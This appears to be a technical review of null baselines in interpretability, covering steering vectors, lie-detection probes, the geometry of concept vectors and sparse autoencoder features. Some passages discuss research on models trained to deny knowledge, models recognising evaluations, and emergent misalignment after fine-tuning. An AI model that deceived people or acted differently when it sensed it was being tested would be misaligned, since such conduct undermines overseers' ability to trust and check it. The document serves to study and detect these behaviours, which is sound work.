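The effect depends on direction, since opposite directions reverse it. But it levels off early, so a strong effect doesn't identify the concept direction precisely. Matching by KL may partly explain this. If the part of a vector that differs from the concept direction has little effect on the model's output, matching allows a larger steering vector. The groups also mix the three nulls, which differ in more than their cosines. Steering with mixtures of the concept direction and random vectors would be a cleaner test.

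The isotropic vectors alone averaged 1.12, or 26.5% of the real effect. This is their floor share, since an untouched model has an effect of zero. The nonzero average is surprising because a random vector and its opposite are equally likely, so any effect that reverses with the sign should cancel out. The remainder must come from effects that both signs share. Apparently, disturbing this layer in an arbitrary direction tends to push these answers the intended way.

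Adding the concept direction changed the score by 4.23, and subtracting it changed the score by −3.90. The part that both signs share is half the sum of these, or 0.17. The general disturbance that dominates for random vectors is therefore nearly absent along the concept direction. Because the two contributions don't simply add up, subtracting 1.12 from the real effect would not isolate the specific part.

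### Directions that passed

A negative result would mean little if no direction could pass the audit, so Luo and colleagues ran the same kind of audit on directions for switching from English to French and for reducing toxic language, in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The language direction passed every test in both models, including the test on its weakest results. The toxicity direction passed only in DeepSeek.

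These passes are weaker evidence than they seem, because the controls were tested against a different sign-randomized null. Luo and colleagues made exactly half the signs in each block of 16 pairs positive and half negative, rather than flipping each sign independently. If each difference is written as dᵢ = d̄ + rᵢ, where rᵢ is the pair's deviation from the average, the balanced signs cancel d̄ and leave only the deviations. Draws from this null should therefore resemble the original direction much less than draws with independent signs would, which makes the null easier to beat. The controls show that a direction can pass an audit of this general design, but not that it could have beaten the null that the sycophancy direction failed to beat.

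The p-values are also less exact, because the real result isn't strictly one more draw from the null. The real labelling gives every pair a plus sign, which no balanced draw can do. None of the three passes held in a sensitivity check that allowed the signs to depart slightly from even odds.

### The right effect for the wrong reason

A direction can outperform every null baseline and still represent something other than the concept it is named after. To test for this, Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one from a user who had the fact wrong and one from a user who had it right. They steered Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite with their sycophancy directions and scored each model in two ways.

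In all four cases, steering made the model favour the correct answer more when the user was wrong, which is the result a researcher would normally report. But in three of the four, it also made the model favour the correct answer less when the user was right. Luo and colleagues suggest that these directions make the model contradict the user whether the user is right or wrong. The "No" and "Yes" in the original pairs could easily have produced such directions.

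Three human raters judged the models' freely written answers. By their ratings, steering raised DeepSeek's rate of stating the correct fact to mistaken users by 17 percentage points, with no loss for users who were right. Qwen's gain was 1.6 points, well within the margin of error. The scores based on answer probabilities had favoured Qwen, so they were a poor guide to what the models wrote.

### Shuffled labels against matched covariance

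A result in *What Would Falsify It?* also depends on whether the null is geometric or repeats the fitting procedure. In its experiments, language models answered multiple-choice questions that included a sentence claiming an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Adding this sentence made Llama-3.2-3B choose that option 64 percentage points more often, but the model's explanations almost never mentioned the expert. The paper tested whether the model still uses the claim about the expert internally when it explains its answer.

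A direction fitted to the model's activations recovered which option the expert had named, with an R² of 0.95. Erasing that direction shifted the model's prediction for the first word of its explanation. The shift was clearly above zero, but only 0.28% as large as the shift caused by having the expert name a different option.

Erasing a random direction with the same covariance as the activations had a smaller effect than erasing the concept direction in all three repetitions, so a researcher who used only this null would have accepted the effect as specific. But directions fitted in the same way as the concept direction, with shuffled labels, produced 61–76% of its effect. The paper had required this share to be below 50%, with a margin for error, so the claim of specificity failed.

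The size of the edits doesn't explain the difference. Erasing a unit-length direction v removes the component h·v from the activation h, and the size of this component varies with the direction. The shuffled-label directions removed about as much as the real one, typically 0.83 to 1.04 times as much. The covariance-matched directions removed about 1.9 times as much as the real one and still had less effect.

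SteerCheck suggests that shuffled labels may leave the fitted direction partly aligned with the original, which could also explain the result. The cosines between the two directions would show how much of the 61–76% comes from this overlap. Without those cosines, the result is good evidence that the effect is not entirely specific to the concept direction, but weak evidence that the labels contributed nothing.

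One experiment in a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, did meet the standard. It set the component along the direction to the value it would have if the expert had named another option, rather than erasing it. The effect beat both nulls in all three repetitions, but the real edits were nearly three times as large as those for shuffled labels and about twelve times as large as those for the covariance-matched directions. This difference in size alone could explain the result. Matching edit sizes in advance, as Luo and colleagues matched off-target KL, would avoid the problem.

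### Random directions as readouts

Concept directions are also used as detectors. A text's score is the dot product of its activations with the direction, and a common measure of success is *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

Reversing a direction reverses its ranking of the examples, so AUROC(−v) = 1 − AUROC(v). Since a random vector is as likely as its opposite, the average AUROC over random directions is 0.5 on any dataset, even one whose two classes are easy to separate. The average is therefore useless as a control, and the relevant measure is how far the AUROCs of individual random directions fall from 0.5.

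A simple model shows what determines this spread. Suppose the activations of both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ, spread over many dimensions, and that the class means differ by a vector δ. For a random direction of length 1 in d dimensions, the gap between the average scores has a standard deviation of ‖δ‖/√d, and the variance of the scores within each class is about tr(Σ)/d, where tr(Σ) is the total variance. The dimension cancels:

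AUROC ≈ Φ(z), where z has mean 0 and standard deviation ‖δ‖ / √(2 tr(Σ))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the squared distance between the class means is a fifth of the total variance within a class, 2.5% of random directions score above 0.73, and if the two are equal, the threshold rises to 0.92. A detector can therefore score high on an easy data set without beating the top 2.5% of random directions.

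Al Zami and colleagues found bands this wide when they tested lie detectors. For each data set, they scored 1,000 random directions and took the central 95% of the AUROCs as a *random band*. One data set, HP-KR, mostly asks a model whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question, and nearly all the lies in it are false denials. Another, Gender-Secret, comes from models trained to deny knowing the user's gender.

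The experiments tested two kinds of direction. The role-play direction is the model's average activation when it plays deceptive characters minus its average when it plays honest ones. The knowledge direction comes from comparing questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer, each followed by the same scripted denial.

| Test set and model | Direction | AUROC | Top of the random band |
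|---|---|---|---|
| HP-KR, all replies, Llama-3.3-70B | Role-play | 0.912 | 0.926 |
| HP-KR, identically worded denials, Llama-3.3-70B | Role-play | 0.721 | 0.733 |
| HP-KR, identically worded denials, Llama-3.3-70B | Knowledge | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Gender-Secret, Llama-3.3-70B | Knowledge | 0.861 | 0.824 |
| Gender-Secret, Mistral-Small-3.1 | Knowledge | 0.440 | 0.765 |

The role-play direction's AUROC of 0.912 is inside the band, although it would suggest strong lie detection if compared with the usual 0.5. The band is so wide because of how the replies are worded. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge, without looking at any activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916. Among replies with identical wording, the band is narrower and the knowledge direction scores above it. However, the lies and honest denials still answer different questions, so the knowledge direction may partly detect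 the topic.

Al Zami and colleagues also used a stricter null for the role-play direction. They had Llama play 35 randomly chosen roles, repeatedly split the roles into two random groups, and computed a direction from each split. These directions share the role-play procedure but have no planned contrast between honesty and deception. The real direction scored 0.899 on average across five data sets, above the null's 97.5th percentile of 0.814, but it did not beat the null on HP-KR.

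The ten roles that Al Zami and colleagues added to an earlier set raised the average by 0.101. Adding random roles to random contrasts often changed the average by as much, and the 97.5th percentile of these changes was 0.253. The role-play direction as a whole therefore seems to detect something about lying on these data sets, but there is little evidence that the choice of the ten new roles mattered.

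### Spread, layers and signs

The random-probe control in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) is harder to interpret. Heidari and colleagues built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model seemed to be talking to a real user or an evaluator. In each of six models, this direction separated benchmark questions from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Random directions averaged about 0.5 at every layer, which they take to confirm that the separation is specific to their direction.

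That average would be 0.5 whatever the models represented. The narrow spread they report across ten seeds is better evidence, but they don't make clear whether each seed used one random direction or averaged several, which would narrow the spread artificially. The benchmark questions and user prompts also differed in topic, style and length, so the spread should be wide. Since 0.7 is the best result among dozens of layers, a fair null would also take the best layer for the random directions.

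Heidari and colleagues did use a control of this kind for a related question, whether the direction's score predicts which prompts lead a model to say that it is being tested. They compared the direction's highest correlation at any layer with the highest that random directions reached. The real direction's correlation was lower in four of the six models. It was higher in Qwen3-32B (0.188 against 0.134) and Olmo3-7B (0.159 against 0.124), but still weak.

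The floor rises above 0.5 if the researcher can choose the sign of each direction after seeing the results. This matters for *contrast-consistent search*, a method for finding a direction that separates true from false statements without using labels. The method doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so the standard evaluation reverses all the predictions if accuracy is below 50%. With that reversal, untrained random probes averaged about 75% accuracy on some easy data sets. The trained probes did better, but their margin over the random probes was much smaller than their margin over 50%.

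The direction they found wasn't unique, either. When researchers repeated the search, requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to all earlier ones, they found at least 20 with only slightly lower average accuracy. High accuracy therefore wasn't enough to identify any one of them as the model's representation of truth.

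## Do angles between concept vectors reflect meaning or high dimension?

A right angle between two concept vectors is weak evidence about meaning, because almost any two vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. A large cosine is more informative, but how large it has to be depends on how evenly the activations fill the space. In one language model, subspaces for the same concept from different topics overlapped 657 times as much as random subspaces would, but only about three to five times as much as subspaces for different concepts.

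### The cosine of two random directions

If we rotate d-dimensional space so that the first of two random unit vectors lies along an axis, the cosine between them is one coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates sum to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. Each coordinate is as likely to be positive as negative, so the cosine has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d.

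For d = 4,096, the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of about 0.016, and 95% of pairs have a cosine between −0.031 and 0.031. A search over many pairs will find larger values. Among the roughly 500,000 pairs formed by 1,000 random vectors, the largest cosine is typically around 0.076 in magnitude.

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which widens this distribution. If two vectors are independent draws with mean zero and covariance Σ, their dot product has variance tr(Σ²), and their squared lengths average tr(Σ). This gives approximately

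sd(cosine) ≈ √tr(Σ²) / tr(Σ) = 1/√(participation ratio)

The participation ratio therefore replaces d as the *effective dimension*. If activations with 4,096 dimensions have a participation ratio of 40, the standard deviation of cosines between random vectors is 0.16, ten times the value for d = 4,096, and a cosine of 0.2 is unremarkable.

The mean cosine can shift too. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) recounts earlier findings that BERT and GPT-2 vectors lie in a narrow cone, so two random sentences look similar, and that a few "rogue" dimensions with extreme values can dominate the cosine. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) found average cosines of 0.52 between image embeddings from CLIP, 0.33 from BLIP2 and 0.07 from DINOv3. For vectors of length 1, the average cosine over many pairs equals the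 squared length of the average vector, so about half of a typical CLIP vector's squared length comes from a component common to all the images.

Adding dimensions doesn't remove this offset. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) shows that the average cosine between independent vectors with only positive entries stays clearly positive as the dimension grows. If the entries are uniform between 0 and 1, for example, it settles near 0.75. Subtracting the mean removes the offset but leaves the wider spread. *Whitening* removes both by rescaling the data so that its variance is equal in every direction, which raises the effective dimension to d.

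### The claim that hierarchies are perpendicular

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) rely on whitening to argue that the vector for a concept such as "animal" is perpendicular to the direction that distinguishes mammals from other animals.

They work with a model's unembedding vectors, the rows of its output matrix. If γ(y) is the vector for token y, the whitened version is

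g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ)

With the final activations transformed to match, adding a vector v to them changes the log-odds between two tokens by v·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)). A good "animal" vector should make animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. It must therefore have the same dot product with every animal word, and the theory sets this product to zero for all other words. From these conditions, Park and colleagues prove that

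v_animal ⟂ (v_mammal − v_animal)

The "mammal" vector is thus the "animal" vector plus a perpendicular part. They also represent a category such as {mammal, bird, fish} as a *polytope*, the shape whose corners are its members' vectors.

They tested this on Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. They used 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. The cosine between each parent vector and the child-minus-parent vector was close to 0, as predicted, but it was not close to 0 when they centred the vectors without whitening them.

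### Made-up categories pass as well

Critics reran the analysis on five nonsense categories, each with roughly a hundred unrelated objects, which should have failed. These categories gave the same right angles and polytopes as the animal categories. Animal categories also gave the same results in a model with random unembedding vectors. Words for joy were perpendicular to the vector for sadness, although the critics expected opposites to point in opposite directions.

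The emotion result is the weakest of these objections. Joy words don't belong to the category "sadness", so the theory predicts that their dot product with the sadness vector is zero. The result does show that two concepts at a right angle could be either opposites or unrelated.

The other two results follow from whitening and the way the categories nest. The proof is simplest when there are at least as many dimensions as tokens and the token vectors are linearly independent. Centring and whitening k tokens then gives them all the same length and makes every pair's dot product the same. (The cosine is −1/(k − 1) rather than exactly 0, because centred vectors sum to zero.)

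1. Choose any group of tokens and let v be the average of its vectors. Every member has the same dot product with v, because each has the same length and the same relation to every other member.
2. The average of any subgroup must also have that dot product with v, and so must v itself.
3. The subgroup's average minus v therefore has a dot product of zero with v.

The words never enter the argument, so any subgroup of any group will pass.

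Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so this exact result doesn't apply to it. But if longer vectors are given more weight, the root-mean-square cosine over all pairs of whitened tokens is still exactly 1/√d, or 0.022 for Gemma, regardless of training. Training can bring "dog" and "cat" closer together, but other pairs then have to be closer to perpendicular, so what the model has learned shows up in which pairs have large cosines, not in the average.

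Polytopes are even easier to obtain. Any finite set of points defines a polytope, and three vectors form a triangle unless they lie on one line. It is also unsurprising that other concepts lie outside the shape, because a polytope with fewer corners than dimensions has no volume in the full space, so a random vector has zero probability of landing inside it. In 2,048 dimensions, it would take roughly 2^1013 random vectors to form a polytope that a new random vector was likely to fall inside.

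### What the shuffled baseline settles

Park and colleagues included a control that answers part of this objection. They shuffled which unembedding vector belongs to which word, which kept the set of vectors and the nesting of the categories but removed the link to meaning. The critics' untrained model is nearly the same control, because its random unembedding vectors have no link to meaning either.

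The clearest result is about whether a category has a vector at all. Park and colleagues fitted each category's vector on 70% of its words and measured how far the other 30% extended along it, on a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0. The held-out words scored close to 1 with the real vectors and close to 0 with the shuffled ones, a difference that high dimension can't explain.

Overlap between the fitting and test sets could contribute to this result. The word lists include plurals and capitalised forms, and Park and colleagues don't mention keeping these together, so "dogs" could be in the fitting set while "Dog" was in the test set. When He and colleagues kept capitalised variants together in their probes of Pythia's output matrix, accuracy fell only slightly, so such overlap probably isn't the main explanation.

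When the fit used all the words, the shuffled vectors were perpendicular like the real ones, as the proof suggests. Park and colleagues attribute this to set inclusion, meaning that every word used for "mammal" was also used for "animal". To break the inclusion, they drew a separate 70% sample for each category. The cosine then stayed near 0 for real vectors but moved to about −0.2 for shuffled ones.

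That −0.2 comes from the sampling. If word vectors are mutually perpendicular and each category vector is the average of its sample, the expected cosine ranges from −0.14 when the child has a fifth of the parent's words to −0.24 when it has half. The real vectors don't show this negative cosine because animal words share a component that is present in both samples.

The right angle would appear just as well if "mammal" were an arbitrary selection of animal words. It is therefore evidence that "animal" is a coherent category, which the held-out words had already shown, but not that the model represents mammals as a subdivision of animals. Replacing each real child category with a random subset of its parent's words would test the claim about hierarchy.

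Their other control paired each child with a randomly chosen parent and gave cosines far from 0, which they take to rule out high dimension as the explanation. However, if child c and parent p are unrelated and equally long, high dimension makes them perpendicular, so the cosine between c − p and p is −0.71. The control shows that the cosine isn't automatically 0, but the value it gave is the one expected from high dimension.

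The similarity between sibling concepts is better evidence that angles reflect meaning. The vectors for "mammal" and "bird" have a substantial cosine, as expected if both contain the "animal" vector, and such cosines fell to nearly zero after shuffling.

An experiment on the model's outputs lacks a comparable baseline. Adding a plant-to-animal vector of length 1 raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average. It changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by an average of −0.06, with a standard deviation of 1.2 across word pairs. A random vector of length 1 would also leave the average reptile-mammal change near 0, with a standard deviation of about √2, or 1.4.

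The first figure is hard to judge because Park and colleagues tested the vector on the same words they used to fit it. Even for two random groups of n₀ and n₁ words, the difference between their averages separates them by about √(d(1/n₀ + 1/n₁)) in a whitened space of d dimensions. Here, that separation is about 9 for two groups of 50 words and 4 for two groups of 250. An effect of 5.1 on held-out words would be much more convincing.

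### Scrambling the dimensions within each condition

The cosine between difference vectors can test whether a model encodes something in the same direction across situations. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* tested models on a game in which they see a made-up word, answer "left" or "right" and receive a reward. All the correct answers reverse at unannounced points. Models inferred the reversal from a single error in some sessions and relearned each word separately in others.

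The paper sorts the activations into eight conditions, defined by the hidden rule, the response and the reward. To test whether the rule has a consistent direction, it pairs the four conditions under one rule with the four under the other and takes the difference within each pair. The *parallelism score* is the average cosine between these four differences, for whichever of the 24 pairings gives the highest average. Choosing the best pairing raises the score above zero even for random vectors, so the theoretical mean of 0 is the wrong baseline.

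The paper's null scrambles the feature order within each condition and then repeats the same choice of pairing. This accounts for the selection effect, but scrambling also destroys the uneven variance that the conditions share. In the real data, the strongest features are strong in every condition, but scrambling moves them to different positions in each one. The null's cosines therefore have a spread of about 1/√D, where D is the number of features, when the spread should depend on the effective dimension. With 100 features and an effective dimension of 10, measured by the participation ratio, the spread would be 0.10 instead of 0.32.

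A stricter null would randomly flip the signs of the principal components in each condition, which would keep each component's strength but break the alignment between conditions.

The paper's main result depends less on this floor, because it compares sessions with and without inference. Just before a new word appeared, the parallelism score for the hidden rule was about 0.70 in sessions with inference and 0.60 in the others. The paper tested the difference by shuffling the session labels across all models. But larger models made the inference more often, and the rule was easier to decode from their activations, so model size may explain part of the difference. Shuffling the labels within each model would control for model size.

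A fine-tuning experiment avoids the problem by comparing the same models before and after training on the game. The score rose from 0.48 to 0.64, and the share of sessions with inference rose from 16% to 76%.

### A null for overlapping subspaces

Some concepts need several directions, so the comparison is between subspaces. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied why a model fine-tuned on narrow bad advice can become misaligned on unrelated questions. Nadaf proposes that the model already represents what kind of person is speaking, and that fine-tuning changes that representation.

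Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical responses after two prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a cautious one. The differences in activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code). If the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors spanning two k-dimensional subspaces, their overlap is

overlap = ‖UᵀV‖² / k

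where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Under the null, each entry of UᵀV is the cosine between two random directions, so its square averages 1/d. Summing the squares over all k² entries and dividing by k gives an expected overlap of k/d. Here that is 4/5,120, or 0.00078, which Nadaf confirmed by simulation. The measured overlap between domains averaged 0.513, or 657 times the null.

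The ratio is large mainly because the null is lenient. Nadaf applied the same procedure to contrasts in writing style and topic, and found overlaps between domains of 0.801 and 0.455, respectively. With topic as the null, the floor share is (0.455 − 0.001) / (0.513 − 0.001), or about 89%. Nearly any contrast extracted this way would pass the random-subspace test.

Nadaf warns against ranking contrasts by this number, since a contrast between formal and casual writing naturally looks much the same in medicine and in code. To test instead whether the persona subspace lies inside the style subspace, the paper combines the four domains into one eight-dimensional subspace per contrast. The overlap is 0.182 between persona and style and 0.097 between persona and topic, so persona is mostly distinct from both.

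These two figures are a more realistic baseline for the original claim. They are 62 to 116 times the random value of 8/5,120, as if the space had roughly 44 to 82 dimensions instead of 5,120. The persona subspaces' overlap with each other, 0.513, is 2.8 to 5.3 times as large as these figures. That still supports a shared persona structure, but much less strongly than the ratio of 657 does.

A relabelling test also supports the distinction, but the p-values Nadaf reports, 0.015 and 0.009, are smaller than the test can produce. The test pools the eight domain subspaces of two contrasts and splits them into two groups of four, in one of 70 ways. Swapping the two groups leaves the overlap unchanged, so at least two of the 70 splits always match the observed value, and p can't fall below 2/70, or about 0.029.

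Nadaf measured the floor directly for a comparison between models. Three misaligned models, each fine-tuned separately, had shifted their activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 after Nadaf removed a component common to all three. The theoretical floor is 1/√5,120, or 0.014. Random adapters processed in the same way reached 0.11, which is about eight times higher but still far below 0.90.

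The theoretical null fails for gradients. Nadaf measured the cosine between the first fine-tuning step and the direction in weight space that makes misaligned answers more probable relative to aligned ones. With around 10¹⁰ parameters, the null's standard deviation is about 0.00001. Insecure code gave a cosine of 0.019, nearly 2,000 standard deviations above zero, but harmless chat gave 0.023. The informative comparison used identical code, presented either as ordinary work or as teaching material. Presenting it as ordinary work pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers.

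Re-randomizing the model's weights would not give a usable null for this measurement. A network with random weights has no meaningful preference between an aligned and a misaligned answer, so the direction that shifts this preference would have nothing to do with misalignment. Both gradients would also pass through the same random layers, which could make them point in similar directions for reasons that don't apply to the trained model.

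## Do sparse autoencoder features beat random baselines?

Sparse autoencoder features clearly beat random baselines at reconstructing a model's activations, and they reappear far more often when researchers retrain the autoencoder. But the margin is often small on the scores researchers usually cite as evidence that features are meaningful. For example, features from a model with random weights can be about as easy to explain as features from a trained model.

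A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) rewrites an activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder computes z, a list of coefficients, and f sets most of them to zero. Each column of W_dec, the decoder, is one direction in the dictionary, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping few coefficients active. The dictionary is *overcomplete*, meaning it has more directions than the activations have dimensions. An SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B might have 73,728 directions for 2,304 dimensions, with about 160 active at once. A direction and its coefficient make a *feature*, and researchers name features after the text that activates them.

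A researcher can randomize either the model or the dictionary. Training an ordinary SAE on a random model tests whether readable features require a trained model. Keeping the trained model and giving the SAE a random dictionary tests whether the SAE had to learn its directions.

### Randomizing the model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions:

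- the model before its first training step
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained input and output embeddings left in place

They also ran the trained model on noise, replacing each token's embedding with a fresh Gaussian vector every time the token occurred.

To score a feature, one language model reads passages that activate the feature and writes an explanation. A language model then uses the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage are where the feature is active. In Pythia-6.9B, the AUROC of these judgements was similar for the trained and random versions, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. Random versions of the smallest models scored lower. The scores come from 100 features per SAE, which may be too few to detect a small difference.

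The features themselves differed between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over the vocabulary, using the entropy −Σ πᵥ ln πᵥ, where πᵥ is the share of the activity that falls on token v. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to 20 tokens has about 3. In trained models the entropy rose with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way. Many of the random models' features detect only one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to explain.

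High entropy alone doesn't show abstraction. The noise control had consistently high entropy because its features had no stable relation to any token. Entropy is therefore useful only alongside an interpretability score. A feature that responds to many different tokens and still has an accurate explanation is better evidence of learning than a feature with only one of these properties.

### Why random networks give readable features

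Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses. One is that the input is already sparse and random layers preserve this. Suppose an input is x = Dz + noise, where z has only a few nonzero entries and D gives each entry a direction. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W·noise

The directions change, but the same entries of z are active. An SAE can therefore find features that were present in the input.

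The other hypothesis is that random networks make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues passed artificial sparse data and plain Gaussian data through a small random network. The sparse data was much easier than the Gaussian data for SAEs to reconstruct with few active features, but this difference nearly disappeared in the network's outputs. GloVe word vectors also became easier to reconstruct after passing through a random network.

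They leave open which effect matters more. The noise control suggests that readable features need consistent embeddings, because an explanation based on the text can't predict activity unrelated to the text. Added sparsity might make features easier to find, but it can't relate them to words.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which studies individual model dimensions without SAEs, supports the first hypothesis. It searched untrained versions of three language models for 175 features each and found none in two models and 11 in the third, Mistral 7B. The untrained models' average scores were still 0.60–0.68, above the 0.5 expected by chance, compared with 0.76–0.84 for the trained models. The paper attributes the above-chance scores to similarities between input embeddings that survive random layers.

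### The reply from SAEBench

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of benchmarks for SAEs, repeats the comparison on one layer of Pythia-1B. It compares SAEs trained on the finished model with SAEs trained on the model before its first training step.

| Measure | What it tests | SAEs on the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few features can identify a concept | Much better |
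| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing a few features removes a classifier's bias | Much better |
| Reconstruction | Whether the model's predictions survive the SAE, relative to deleting the activations | Much better |
| Automatic interpretability | Whether an explanation predicts when a feature is active | Slightly better |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing a few features harms only the intended classifier | Worse |

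Karvonen and colleagues warn that they designed these measures to compare SAEs on the same model. An ordinary linear probe on all the activations reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one. Changes in probe accuracy therefore start from a different level in each model, which could explain the reversed result for targeted probe perturbation.

That measure may also be faulty. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that the measure's scores fall as an SAE trains if the test removes 50 or more features. On artificial data with known features, spurious correlation removal scored a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. The results from these two measures, one for and one against the trained model, should therefore carry little weight.

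The sparse-probing result is more convincing, and it doesn't contradict Heap and colleagues, who claim only that average interpretability scores can fail to show whether a model was trained. But Karvonen and colleagues used only the initial model as a baseline, and the gap might be smaller with a stricter one. Heap and colleagues found that models with re-randomized weights resembled the trained model more closely than the initial model did, perhaps because their weights had the same overall size as the trained model's.

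### Randomizing the dictionary

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and restricted what the SAE could learn. They used three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** The directions stay at their random starting values, and the encoder learns when to use them.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction can move, but its cosine with its starting value must stay at or above 0.8.
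- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights stay random, and the SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The headline results look bad for SAEs because the baselines scored about as well as fully trained SAEs. The baselines scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability (0.90 for full training), 0.69 on sparse probing (0.72), and 0.73 on causal editing (0.72). Causal editing tests whether swapping feature values can change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

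No single baseline achieved all these scores. These are the averages over three seeds for one common type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

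The 0.69 comes from a frozen decoder and the 0.73 from a soft-frozen one. The high interpretability scores also depend on a trained encoder. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5.

The right baseline depends on which part of the SAE a measure uses. Sparse probing and automatic interpretability use only the coefficients, which come from the encoder. The encoder still learns when the decoder is frozen, so a frozen decoder is a poor null for these measures and a frozen encoder is a better one. Guessing scores 0.5, so the frozen encoder's floor share for sparse probing is (0.64 − 0.5) / (0.72 − 0.5), or about 64%. That is still high, probably because the test picks the best of 73,728 features for each concept, and some random features will correlate with that concept.

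Causal editing needs a different reference point because its score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing can score about 0.5. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE failed completely, with zero explained variance and chance-level probing accuracy. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The measure is therefore not very informative about SAEs in that model, whichever baseline one uses.

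In tests by Korznikov and colleagues, fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing, although the researchers describe the baselines as matching trained SAEs. With three seeds each, the remaining comparisons could easily have missed real differences. However, the best baseline trailed by 0.03 in sparse probing, which is within the benchmark's noise. Chanin reran the test on a single SAE from the same layer and estimated that two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 to be distinguishable.

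### How random is a soft-frozen dictionary?

A soft-frozen direction has more freedom than its name suggests. If u is its random starting direction, it can become

v = 0.8u + 0.6w

where w is any direction perpendicular to u. Up to 36% of its squared length can therefore be learned. In 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between u and any given target has a standard deviation of only 0.02, but training can raise it to about 0.6. With 73,728 starting directions to choose from, the best can reach about 0.67.

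Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has a chance below 10⁻³¹⁵ of being within reach of any starting direction. The dictionary therefore almost certainly can't contain the feature's exact direction, but it needn't be random, because a direction with a cosine of 0.6 to a feature carries a good deal of information about it. In the SteerCheck audit, directions that only partly resembled the original direction had most of its effect.

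They also tried stricter limits, which show how much the permitted movement matters:

| Minimum cosine with the start | Share of squared length free to change | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0% | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 19% | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 36% | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

Freeing 10% of the squared length closes 62% of the gap in explained variance between the frozen and fully trained SAEs, and 75% of the gap in causal editing. Small learned parts can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose 160 equally active directions of length 1 each have a learned component of length 0.31, all pointing the same way. The learned components sum to a length of about 50, while the random remainders mostly cancel and sum to about 12.

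The soft-frozen decoder is therefore closer to a partly trained SAE than to a random one. Korznikov and colleagues tracked an ordinary SAE and found that after 10% of training, most directions still had cosines near 0.8 with their starting values, while explained variance had already reached 0.82, compared with 0.86 at the end. The baseline shows that good scores don't require a feature's direction to be accurate, but it can't show that random directions would do as well. On causal editing, the frozen ones did much worse.

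### Artificial data with known features

High explained variance doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features either. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. They trained four types of SAE with the correct dictionary size and number of active features. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients for each input, recovered 43%.

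These percentages count rare and common features equally. The SAEs mostly recovered the common ones. With the frequencies used here, the most common 7–9% of features account for 50–59% of all activity, and the top 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE could therefore miss most of the features and still capture much of the activity in a typical input.

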